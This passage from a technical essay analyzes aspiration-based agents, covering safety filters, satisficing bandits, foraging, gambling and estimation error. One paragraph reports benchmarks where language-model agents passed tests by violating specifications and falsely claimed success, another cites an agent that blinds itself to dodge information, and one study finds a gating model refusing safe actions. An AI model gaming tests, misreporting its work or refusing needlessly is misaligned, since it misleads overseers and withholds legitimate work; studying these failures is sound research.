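One of their experiments shows that too much caution can increase collisions. When they penalized only optimistic errors, with no incentive to keep the values close to the true ones, the network classified every state as unsafe. It therefore never mistook an unsafe state for a safe one, but the vehicles collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice as often as without a filter (17.8%). The filter was always in control, and the learned values probably no longer indicated which way to steer.

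### Adjusting the margin and replanning during operation

A controller can also change its margin as it goes. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the learned safety value of each action with the value implied by the next state. If the action's value was too optimistic by more than the current margin, this counts as an error. After each step, the method updates a parameter α that sets the margin:

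α(next) = α(now) + λ · (target error rate − error)

Here error is 1 or 0, and λ sets how quickly α adjusts. Errors lower α, which widens the margin. After enough errors, the margin becomes infinite and a learned backup policy takes over. In two simulated driving tasks, this method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

The guarantee covers the long-run error rate, so it is weak for short episodes. With λ = 0.05 and an initial α of 0.1, the error rate is guaranteed to be within 19/T of the target after T steps, so after 100 steps it could still be 19 percentage points too high. The method compares the learned values only with each other, so it can't detect an error that makes them all too high by the same amount. Similarly, a constant error in the simplex planner's corners produces no drift until the last step. Huriot and colleagues also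 don't certify that the backup policy is safe.

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy with replanning. They first calculate a cautious estimate of the states from which the policy reaches its goal safely. If a drone is outside this region, their method samples states near the region's edge and looks for another ball of states from which the policy succeeds. If the drone is outside that ball too, a predictive controller tries to steer it back into a certified region. In 500 simulated races against another drone, this combination succeeded more often than any method they compared it with.

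Like the car's replanning, recovery is possible only if the states the drone can still reach overlap with a certified region. The calculation also has to finish within the 100 milliseconds between the drone's actions, but the full method took 126 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

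## Bandit learners, foragers and gamblers with a target out of reach

The car that overestimated its brakes could have stopped by braking earlier, but some agents have a target that no option meets on average, however early they act. Their behavior depends on how they use the target in their decisions.

### A bandit rule that explores until it meets its target

In a bandit problem, a target above the best arm's average reward is out of reach from the first trial. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a learning rule for such problems called Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS). On every trial, the agent chooses the arm with the highest value of

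I = ρ · (m − S)

where ρ is the arm's share of all trials so far, m is its average reward so far, and S is the target.

Suppose one arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4. If the target is 0.55, only the better arm has a positive value once the averages are accurate, and choosing it increases its share of the trials, so the agent stays with it. If the target is 0.3, both arms have positive values, which increase with their shares of the trials. If 90% of the trials have been on the worse arm, its value is 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 and the better arm's is 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04, so the agent stays with the worse arm.

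If the target is 1, both values are negative, and a smaller share of trials now raises an arm's value by bringing it closer to zero. An agent with 90% of its trials on the better arm values that arm at −0.27 and the other at −0.06, so it tries the worse arm next. In the long run, the agent equalizes the two values by dividing its trials in inverse proportion to the arms' shortfalls. These are 0.3 and 0.6, so the better arm gets two thirds of the trials. The agent never settles on one arm, because more trials don't increase either arm's reward.

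| Target | Long-run share of the better arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 0.71 | 97% | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 67% | 0.60 |

The harvest agents maximized when they estimated that their target was out of reach. An RS agent instead spreads its trials more evenly the further its target lies above the best arm.

Shinriki and colleagues explain this behavior by adding S to every value, which doesn't change the ranking:

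I + S = (1 − ρ) · S + ρ · m

The agent therefore acts as if each arm's expected reward were a weighted average of the target and the arm's average reward so far. It treats an arm it has hardly tried as if the arm met the target. This is a kind of outer estimate, and evidence corrects it only for arms that the agent keeps choosing. In one simulation, an agent with a target of 0.6 had to alternate between two arms that paid off with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. After 100 trials it could choose freely, and it dropped the worse arm, whose estimate then rose back towards 0.6. Calculated from the formula, that estimate is about 0.58 by the 1,000th trial, although the agent still has the records of all 50 times it tried the arm.

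### Lowering the target

The main simulations used eight arms, each with a random probability between 0 and 1 of paying 1 point. Shinriki and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs and measured regret, the total expected reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. When the target was halfway between the two best arms' probabilities, RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺, a method that explores much as a maximizer does while no arm meets the target. When the target was 1, the regret of RS rose at a constant rate.

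We can estimate the slope of that line from a typical case, with eight arms whose average rewards are 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 8/9. With a target of 1, RS would choose the best arm on 37% of trials and earn about 0.22 points less per trial than it would by always choosing that arm. Choosing at random would earn 0.39 less.

A second version of RS lowers the target as evidence comes in. For each arm j other than the apparent best arm g, it calculates

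τ = exp(−n · D),  S(j) = m(g) + (m(g) − m(j)) · τ/(1 − τ)

Here n is the number of trials of arm j, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly arm j's record fits the assumption that it is as good as arm g. The new target is the highest S(j) or the original target, whichever is lower. In the two-arm example, D is 0.19. If the observed averages match the true ones, the target falls from 1 to 0.89 after five trials of the worse arm, 0.75 after ten and 0.71 after twenty.

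The adjusted agent tries the better arm more and more times before each return to the worse one. It makes its 11th trial of the worse arm after about 68 trials of the better arm, and its 21st after about 930. By then it has lost 6 points, while an agent with a fixed target of 1 would have lost about 95. In the simulations with eight arms, the adjusted version also had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺ when the original target was 1.

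The adjustment resembles clipping because it lowers the target to just above the estimated ceiling. It also makes the agent behave almost like a maximizer, which reduces regret by definition but is an improvement only if someone wants the highest reward when the target is out of reach. Shinriki and colleagues consider continued exploration reasonable for an agent that cares only about its target. They also note that an earlier proof of finite regret, for a fixed target between the two best arms, doesn't cover the adjusted version.

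Other work mostly assumes that the target is achievable. Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, combined RS with neural networks and reported lower regret than rival methods, but on their artificial data the target was 0.65, slightly below the level they considered optimal. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) counts only shortfalls below the target as losses. If some option exceeds the target, its algorithm, SELECT, keeps the expected total loss below a constant however long the agent plays. For one class of problems, the paper proves that this loss must be at least of the order of 1/Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the best option exceeds the target. So an agent whose target is only just achievable may still need a long search.

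### Hungry animals and variable food

Shinriki and colleagues compare RS with foraging animals that seem to change their attitude to risk when they are short of food. The classic experiment, by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam in 1980, used small North American birds called yellow-eyed juncos. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, one feeder always gave the same amount of seed, and the other gave varying amounts with the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the steady feeder, and those short of energy preferred the variable one.

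Stephens turned this into the energy-budget rule in 1981. A small bird in winter needs a reserve R at dusk to survive the night. If its reserve is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it survives with probability

1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When μ is above R, a larger σ lowers this probability, and when μ is below R, a larger σ raises it. For a bird that needs 10 units, the chances of survival are:

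| Expected reserve | Steadier food (σ = 1) | More variable food (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 2% |
| 9 | 16% | 37% |
| 11 | 84% | 63% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% |

A bird that misjudges how much food it can expect picks the wrong feeder. If it can expect 11 units but believes it will get only 9, it chooses the variable feeder and lowers its chance of survival from 84% to 63%. If it can expect only 9 but believes it will get 11, it chooses the steadier feeder and lowers its chance from 37% to 16%.

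The evidence for the rule is mixed. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. They add that the rule wrongly predicts sequences of choices. Under the rule, a bird that picks the variable food and gets a bad result should stay with the variable food because it is even further behind, but monkeys and people often switch after a loss.

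*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) defends a weaker version of the rule. The choice hardly matters when the expected reserve is far from the threshold (see the first and last rows of the table), so natural selection would put little pressure on animals to choose correctly there. It also notes that experiments with negative results tended to use larger species, which are less likely to starve overnight. Both points are plausible, but they make the rule harder to refute, since an animal that shows no preference may have been too far from its threshold.

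Other studies suggest that the size of the variation in reward and the way animals learn about it also affect how they respond to risk. Shafir's *Risk-sensitive foraging* (2000) found that among nectar-feeding animals, sensitivity to risk depended strongly on how large the variation was relative to the average reward. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food when the travel time between patches was short. When longer travel times made the environment poorer, they neither avoided variable food nor preferred it. In people, *Gambling on an empty stomach* found that hunger changed attitudes to risks that participants had learned from experience, but not to risks that the researchers had described.

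An animal may also have more than one threshold. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, surviving the night is worth 5, surviving with enough energy to reproduce is worth 7, and starving is worth 0. The average reserve is enough to survive but not to reproduce, so steady food is worth 5. Moderately variable food, which always leads to survival and leads to reproduction half the time, is worth 6. Highly variable food, which leads to starvation or reproduction with equal probability, is worth 3.5. Such a model could explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an intermediate amount of variation in one experiment.

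RS resembles these animals only loosely. It favors arms the agent has rarely tried, whereas the energy-budget rule favors food that varies. The RS formula has no term for variability, so it treats a steady arm and a variable arm alike if they have the same share of trials and the same average reward so far.

### Bold play

Large bets can give a gambler her best chance of reaching a fixed sum when the odds are against her. Consider a gambler who holds a quarter of the sum she needs. Each bet doubles her stake with probability p = 0.4 and otherwise loses it, and she plays until she reaches her goal or has nothing left. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy gives her a better chance than bold play, which means staking everything she has, or just what she needs to reach the goal if that is less.

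Let F(x) be the chance that bold play succeeds from a fraction x of the goal. As Siegrist explains in *How to Gamble If You Must*, the first bet gives

F(x) = p · F(2x) if x is at most 1/2

F(x) = p + (1 − p) · F(2x − 1) if x is at least 1/2

with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. From a quarter of the goal, she has to win twice in a row, so F(1/4) = p² = 0.16. If she instead always bets 1/n of the goal and starts with k such units, her chance is

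(rᵏ − 1)/(rⁿ − 1), where r = (1 − p)/p

For bets of 1/8, k is 2 and n is 8, which gives 5%. The table also shows a casino where the odds favor her:

| Strategy | 40% chance of winning each bet | 60% chance of winning each bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 16% | 36% |
| Bets of 1/4 | 12% | 42% |
| Bets of 1/8 | 5% | 58% |
| Bets of 1/16 | 0.6% | 80% |

The gambler ends with either the whole goal or nothing, so her chance of success equals her expected final fortune as a fraction of the goal. At a 40% chance of winning, each bet costs her 20% of the stake on average. Bold play gives her a better chance than small bets because she bets less in total. Suppose she starts with 1/4 of the goal. In bold play she stakes 1/4 and, if she wins, another 1/2, for an average total of 0.45, which costs her 0.09 and leaves 0.16. With bets of 1/8, she plays about eight rounds and stakes about 1.0 in total,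 which costs her 0.2 and leaves 0.05.

To prove that bold play is optimal, it is enough to show that she can't improve her chances by making one different bet and then returning to bold play:

p · F(x + y) + (1 − p) · F(x − y) ≤ F(x)

for every fortune x and every permitted stake y. If she starts with a bet of 1/8 instead of 1/4, for example, her chance falls from 16% to 14%. Since no single bet can raise F on average, no sequence of bets can do so either.

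Bold play isn't the only optimal strategy. A gambler with 3/8 of the goal stakes all of it under bold play, but she does equally well by staking only 1/8 to try to reach one half first. A limit on stakes can also change which strategy is optimal. If the limit is 1/n of the goal for a whole number n, betting as much as is useful is still optimal, but *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) shows that this is not necessarily so for limits between such values.

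When the odds are in her favor, small bets are best, a result that *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* attributes to Ross. With no minimum bet and unlimited time, she can bring her chance of success as close to 100% as she likes. The best strategy therefore depends on the odds. A gambler who plays boldly because she mistakes a 60% chance for 40% succeeds 36% of the time, when bets of 1/16 would have given her 80%. If she mistakes 40% for 60% and bets 1/16, she succeeds 0.6% of the time, when bold play would have given her 16%. In *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974) found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the odds, so a gambler doesn't always have to estimate them first.

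### Chance of success or expected value

The gambler and the bird both maximize the chance of reaching a threshold, even though in the simplest model the bird doesn't care how far its reserve exceeds that threshold. Houston and Rosenström therefore reject the view that the energy-budget rule describes satisficing. When such an agent expects to fall short, it gains from variance, because a larger shortfall is no worse than a small one and a good result may still take it past the threshold.

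An aspiration agent has no such reason to gamble. Suppose it enters the unfair casino with 1/4 and aims for an expected fortune of 1. Every bet reduces its expected fortune, so the highest expected fortune it can achieve is the 1/4 it already has. It therefore lowers its aspiration to 1/4 and never bets, whereas the gambler with the same goal stakes everything.

In the favorable casino, the aspiration agent can instead be the one that bets boldly, while the gambler makes small bets if she has plenty of time. Suppose the agent starts with 0.25, may bet four times and still aims for an expected fortune of 1. Each bet earns 20% of the stake on average, so the highest expected fortune it can reach is 0.25 · 1.2⁴ = 0.52. The agent therefore clips its target to 0.52, which it can only meet by staking everything on all four bets, and it loses everything in 87% of cases. An aspiration of 0.30 would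 require only four bets of 1/16.

So an agent that targets an expected value takes risks only when the options with high enough averages are risky. The harvest agent entered the raffle only because its average payout was higher than the neighbor's offer. An aspiration agent is indifferent between two feeders with the same average, even if it is close to starving, so its designer can have it choose the steadier one.

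### Language models given impossible tasks

Researchers have also tested language-model agents on tasks that they can't complete as specified. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% and 54% of the tasks in two sets based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of shorter problems. An option to stop and flag the task for a human lowered the 54% to 9%. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed tools that 1,036 tasks required, and nine models wrongly went ahead on 23.5% to 73.9% of them. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that six models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses after a tool had failed, but in 0.8% when they had to fill in a structured report. In *Empty Commitments*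 (2026), four models without the necessary tools promised something they couldn't deliver in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have already done it in another 8.7%. These rates can't be compared directly with the results for aspiration agents, because none of the tests has the model estimate a set of achievable returns. The test by Cheng and colleagues comes closest, since models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, but that judgment is yes-or-no, with no ceiling, floor or slack. The other three tests don't separate models that misjudged what was possible from models that judged it correctly and went ahead anyway.

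## When estimation error makes a target-seeking agent maximize, and which fixes help

A satisficer's goal allows it to maximize, as Armstrong pointed out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) later explained why a goal with an upper limit is different. If a policy meets a satisficer's threshold, any policy with a higher expected return does too, so the satisficer is always free to choose it. An agent that wants its expected return to fall within a range can't always choose the policy with the higher return, because that return may be above the range.

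In the essay's example, the options are worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one, the agent chooses between the other two, and it wants an expected value between 4 and 6. Always taking the better option averages (5 + 10 + 10)/3 = 8.3, which is too high. Only two of the eight deterministic policies are acceptable, and both make cyclic choices. One takes 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10. No ranking of the options produces these choices, so the agent isn't maximizing some other quantity either.

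The designers of aspiration agents similarly reply to Armstrong that the agent should aim at a value, not at or above it. This works only if the agent knows what its options are worth. Suppose it believes that they are worth 0, 2.5 and 5, half their true values. It then estimates that the circular policies average 2.5. The only deterministic policy it expects to average between 4 and 6 is taking the better option every time, which it estimates at 4.2. The agent therefore maximizes and actually averages 8.3.

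*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* reserves the word "maximizer" for agents that run an optimization algorithm on an objective, because any behavior maximizes some function. The conditions below instead concern behavior, specifically when an aspiration agent takes the same actions as a maximizer.

### An understated ceiling with clipping

Under the rescaling rule, an agent that reaches λ = 1 stays there. If its aspiration is at or above the current state's estimated ceiling, clipping sets it to that ceiling, which is also the highest estimated ceiling of any action. Only an action with this ceiling can be the over-achieving candidate, and the formula for p gives it probability 1. The action aspiration is then at the top of the action's range, so λ = 1, and rescaling sets the next aspiration to the next state's estimated ceiling. The same steps repeat until the episode ends.

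From then on, the agent follows the policy with the highest estimated return. This is the true maximizing policy if the estimates rank the actions correctly, which they often do early in training, even though their magnitudes are still wrong. The agent keeps maximizing estimated return even after large gains, because the rescaling rule doesn't account for them.

A milder underestimate can also force extreme actions. Suppose the orchard agent can only rest or work at full effort each day, and estimates the daily capacity at 2.5 apples instead of 4. Its target of 8 is below its estimated four-day maximum of 10. It works on the first day because it believes the other three can bring only 7.5 apples. They could actually bring 12, so with exact estimates it could rest. The same reasoning makes it work on the second and third days. It works on the fourth with probability 20%, and collects 12.8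 apples in total on average.

Estimation error also matters when an agent delegates. A commenter on Armstrong's first essay warned that a satisficer might build a maximizing helper, which might continue after the satisficer has what it wanted. An aspiration agent would reject such a helper if it predicted that the helper would exceed the target, but not if it underestimated what the helper can do. The SatisfIA designers acknowledge that their agent might cause others to maximize, but leave that problem outside the project.

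### An overstated ceiling with shortfalls carried forward

Under the subtraction rule, an agent that overestimates the highest return it can achieve may end up maximizing its return. How long it does so depends on both the target and the error.

Suppose a season has N days, the agent starts at effort e, and r is the true daily capacity divided by the estimated one. With k days left, the next day's effort is (k − r)/(k − 1) times today's. Over a long season, these factors multiply to about (N/k)^(1−r), so the agent reaches full effort when the number of days left is about

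k ≈ N · e^(1/(1−r))

For the 100-day season in which the agent expected 8 apples a day instead of 4, e is 25% and r is 1/2. The formula gives 6.25 days, which agrees with the six days of full effort found earlier.

The next table uses a much smaller error, an overestimate of 10%. The agent expects 4.4 apples a day instead of 4, and the most it can actually get over the 100 days is 400 apples.

| Target | Share of true ceiling | Final days at full effort | Shortfall at the end |
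|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 90% | 11 | 4.6 apples |
| 320 | 80% | 3 | 1.4 apples |
| 280 | 70% | 1 | 0.5 apples |
| 240 | 60% | 0 | 0.3 apples |

The agent with the highest target misses it by only about 1%, so the error is hard to notice from the totals alone. But the agent behaves like a maximizer for the last 11 days.

### A target close to the true ceiling

An agent can also come close to maximizing with exact estimates, if its target leaves little slack below the ceiling. Every action that a maximizer wouldn't take lowers the return that is still achievable. Adding up these losses gives an exact formula:

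C(s₀) − expected return = E[ Σₜ ( C(sₜ) − C(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

An agent that hits its target must therefore give up, on average, exactly its slack over the episode. If every non-maximizing action lowers the expected return by at least g, the agent can take at most slack/g such actions per episode on average. For example, an agent that can buy one apple a day for ten days and aims for 9.5 apples will skip an average of half a purchase per episode, so it might buy an apple every day in half of all episodes.

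In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017), an agent sees two random numbers and takes one, and its expected result must fall within a very narrow range. Armstrong finds that for one such range, maximizing is a good policy and all good policies are close to it. If the numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the larger averages 2/3, so this happens when the target is just below 2/3.

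The policies are closer in their returns than in their actions, though. With a slack of 0.01, the agent can take the smaller number in up to 20% of cases, if it does so only when the two numbers are nearly equal. With a slack of 0.0001, it can still do so in 2% of cases. A small slack therefore allows moderate choices only where they make little difference to the return.

Better estimates don't help here. Only a lower target does, or a wider range that extends downwards.

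### A threshold goal

An agent with a threshold goal corrects only errors that would leave it short of the threshold. Suppose the orchard agent estimates the capacity at 3 apples a day and starts at 67% effort. With a target of 8 and the subtraction rule, it slows down when it gets ahead and ends with 8.3 apples. If its goal is at least 8, it has no reason to slow down. It ends with 10.7 apples if it keeps its initial pace, but working at full effort and ending with 16 would satisfy the goal equally well.

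Dima and colleagues' algorithm can put an upper limit on such a goal later in the episode, when the next state offers a wider range of returns than the action that led there. Returns range from 2 to 4 for the bus ride to the market and from 3 to 6 at the market itself. A goal of at least 2.5 becomes a range from 2.5 to 4 for the bus and from about 4.1 to 5.6 at the market, so the agent may no longer always buy two packs. In the orchard, nothing is random and the two ranges are equally wide, so the goal of at least 8 never gets an upper limit during the season.

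An upper limit isn't enough to make an agent moderate. *Agents that don't become maximisers* concedes that an agent with a range goal may mix an extreme policy with an inefficient one, as in the coin toss between six apples and none. In the comments, Armstrong judges such an agent no better than a satisficer in this respect. That seems too harsh, since the upper limit at least excludes policies that are extreme in every run, though the agent still needs separate criteria to avoid the mixtures.

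Another commenter asked what would stop such an agent from gathering resources without limit to make success slightly more certain. Armstrong replied that nothing would, but that the agent doesn't need to gather them, since a 90% chance of 1 already has an expected value of 0.9. People disagree about whether AI models will behave this way. The opening post of the forum discussion *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* (2026) argues that current models stop at "good enough" and don't try to maximize their certainty. One participant answered that they stop because their capabilities are limited, and that a more capable model with the same values would maximize. Observing current models can't settle this, because both sides expect them to stop.

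### Telling the causes apart

An observer who can see the agent's estimates can tell most of these cases apart by comparing λ with the gains. The table assumes the rescaling rule, except for the overstated ceiling, which leads to maximizing under subtraction. For the threshold goal, λ is the relative position of the threshold.

| Cause | λ | Clipping of the state's aspiration | Effort | Gains compared with predictions |
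|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated ceiling | Stuck at 1 | At the start | Full throughout | Higher |
| Target truly out of reach | Stuck at 1 | At the start | Full throughout | As predicted |
| Overstated ceiling | Rises to 1 | Only near the end | Rises | Lower |
| Little slack | Just below 1 | None | High | As predicted |
| Threshold goal | Below 1 | None | Can be full throughout | As predicted |

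If λ stays at 1, the target may be out of reach, or the agent may only believe it is. Comparing the agent's actual gains with the gains it expected shows which. An agent that expects 1.5 apples from a day at full effort and picks 4 has underestimated the most it can pick.

Rising effort is an early warning of overestimation. In the 100-day season with a twofold overestimate, effort rises from 25% to 35% by mid-season, long before the agent reaches its limit. With the 10% overestimate and a target of 360, effort rises only from 82% to 87%, which an observer could easily miss.

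Random variation in daily gains makes these errors harder to detect. If daily gains have a standard deviation σ and the prediction is off by δ, it takes about (2σ/δ)² days before the average error is twice its standard error. Suppose a day at full effort brings either 8 apples or none, with equal probability, depending on the weather, and the agent expects 1.5. Then σ is 4 and δ is 2.5, so an observer needs about ten days to detect the error, but the season may last only four.

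### Two kinds of conservative estimate

The SatisfIA researchers note that two more moderate reference policies could set the ends of the estimated range, in place of the minimizing and maximizing policies. The agent would then take extreme actions less often. This idea distinguishes two kinds of caution that have the same effect on the estimated ceiling.

Suppose two orchard agents both put their ceiling at 6 apples, although the true ceiling is 16. The first uses working at full effort as its upper reference policy, but wrongly values it at 6. The second uses working at 37.5% effort, and correctly values it at 6. Both clip their target of 8 to 6 and set λ to 1, so the first works at full effort and brings home 16 apples, while the second works at 37.5% effort and brings home 6.

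The harm therefore depends on which policy the agent follows when λ is 1. If the upper reference policy is moderate, undervaluing it does little harm. An agent that believed 37.5% effort would bring only 2.25 apples would clip its target to 2.25, follow the same policy and still end with 6 apples.

The same distinction applies to the floor. An agent that wrongly believes it can't bring home fewer than 4 apples clips a target of 3 up to 4. It sets λ to 0, follows the minimizing policy and brings home nothing.

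A designer should therefore choose the policies that define the range cautiously and estimate their returns as accurately as possible. But caution can also make the agent undershoot, as when the agent with the moderate reference policy fell 2 apples short of an easy target. A reference policy of 75% effort would have a true value of 12, which leaves room for a target of 8 and still prevents full effort when the agent clips.

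This protection holds only if the agent takes the reference policy's own action when it clips. An agent that may pick any action could still work at full effort on one day and plan to do less afterwards. A reliably moderate reference policy may also be hard to find. In Dumas's example with an expected return of 20λ², a relative position of 0.9 at every step still yields 81% of the maximum. Dima and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's caution by how little it departs from a default policy learned by watching people. That default policy could also serve as a reference policy if the people behave moderately.

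### Where to put the margin

A safety margin can prevent maximizing if it lowers the target, but it can cause maximizing if it lowers the estimated ceiling. Suppose the orchard agent correctly estimates its ceiling at 16 apples, its target is 14, and the designer wants a margin of 4.

If the designer subtracts the margin from the ceiling, the agent believes it can pick at most 12 apples, or 3 a day. It clips the target to 12, sets λ to 12/12 = 1, and brings home 16. If the designer instead caps the target at 12 and leaves the ceiling at 16, λ is 12/16 = 75%, and the agent brings home 12.

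Pessimistic learning methods designed for maximizing agents lower the estimated values, so an aspiration agent that uses them unchanged underestimates the achievable returns, which is the harmful kind of error. Predictive controllers avoid this problem because their tightened limits restrict where the machine may go and their backup plans are chosen to be safe. When an aspiration agent clips, it instead falls back on its upper reference policy, which is usually the maximizing one.

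### Replanning from the original target

Replanning can stop the agent that expected 1.5 apples a day from overshooting its target. It still maximizes on the first day, working at full effort and picking 4 apples, because it hasn't yet learned how many it can pick. Suppose it then corrects its estimate to 4 a day. It needs 4 more apples and could pick 12, so it works at 33% effort for the remaining three days and ends with exactly 8.

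As in the frost example, the agent has to go back to the original target. If it kept λ = 1, it would aim for all 12 remaining apples.

Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with an imperfect model could prefer actions that provide information, which would help it find errors while there is still slack. But an agent whose goal refers to its own estimates may have a reason to avoid information. In the discussion of *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong imagines an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to lie between 40% and 60%. This agent is better off not watching a video that would settle the question. In the discussion of the earlier essay, he expects that an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below a threshold would blind itself or turn itself off. Building regular measurements into the agent's fixed decision rule is therefore safer than letting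 the agent decide whether to make them.

| Fix | Error it corrects | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower value estimates | Overstated ceiling | Achievable targets look out of reach | Clipping leads to maximizing |
| Moderate reference policies | Limits the harm from an understated ceiling | Ambitious targets become unavailable | The policy is less moderate than it seems, or the agent takes other actions |
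| Margin on the target | Overstated ceiling, up to the size of the margin | Lower return than the user wanted | The error exceeds the margin, or the ceiling is understated |
| Carrying shortfalls and surpluses forward | Either error, in part | Uneven effort, and a biased average when luck moves the aspiration out of reach | Too little time or slack remains |
| Replanning with corrected estimates | Either error, once the gains reveal it | Measurements and computation | Noise hides the error until the slack is gone |

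No single fix in the table handles both overestimates and underestimates without depending on time. The most useful combination is probably a moderate upper reference policy and a margin on the target. The reference policy limits what the agent does when it underestimates, and the margin gives it time to replan when it overestimates. Two of the fixes can make an otherwise moderate agent maximize. Lower value estimates can do this from the first day, and carrying shortfalls forward can do it towards the end.

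### When the target seems out of reach

An agent whose target exceeds its estimated ceiling could lower the target further than clipping would, do nothing, or ask. The best response depends on whether the estimate is right, which the agent doesn't know. In both columns of the next table, the agent expects 1.5 apples a day, has a target of 8 and uses the rescaling rule.

| Response | True capacity 1.5: target out of reach | True capacity 4: target achievable |
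|---|---|---|
| Clip to the estimated ceiling | 6 apples | 16 apples |
| Lower the target to 75% of the estimated ceiling | 4.5 apples | 12 apples |
| Do nothing | 0 apples | 0 apples |
| Ask, and learn the true capacity | Up to 6, as the user prefers | 8 apples |

Clipping gives the best result if the estimate is right and the largest overshoot if it is wrong. Lowering the target to a fixed share of the estimated ceiling limits the agent's effort to that share, however wrong the estimate is. This works only if the target ends up clearly below the ceiling. The adjusted bandit rule of Shinriki and colleagues lowers the target to just above the best arm's apparent average, so the agent still behaves almost like a maximizer.

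In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) combine lowering the target with doing nothing. They built a small language model that decides which of several proposed actions a software agent may carry out. It scores each action on four goals, such as security and speed, and follows the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation. If no action meets the current aspirations, the model lowers the aspiration for one preselected goal by one step. Each goal also has a minimum acceptable level that the model may not give up, which is different from the floor of an achievable set. If every action falls below at least one minimum, the model rejects them all, for example when the only ways to recover disk space are to wipe a live database or to crack passwords.

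In all 80 tests with only unacceptable actions, the model rejected every action. A version that had to choose one of the proposed actions could not do this. But the refusals depend on estimated scores, so the model can refuse needlessly when it underrates an action. In tests that included a safe action, the model chose it 71% of the time and refused the other 29%. A simpler model with an option to refuse, but without Selten's rules, refused only 12.5% of the time. Hegelich and colleagues present the extra refusals as the downside of caution, and the model approved no unsafe action in these tests.

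Refusing works well for a gate that approves or blocks commands, because blocking usually leaves things as they are. In other tasks, doing nothing can be an extreme action. It is the minimizing policy in the orchard and the worst available choice for a car heading for a wall.

Asking is the only response in the table that can reach the target when the estimate is too low, but it takes someone's time and depends on what that person knows. If the agent reports only that 8 apples are impossible and that it can get at most 6, the user may well tell it to get as many as it can, and it will bring home 16. The agent should also report how its gains have compared with its predictions, which could show the user that the estimate is wrong.
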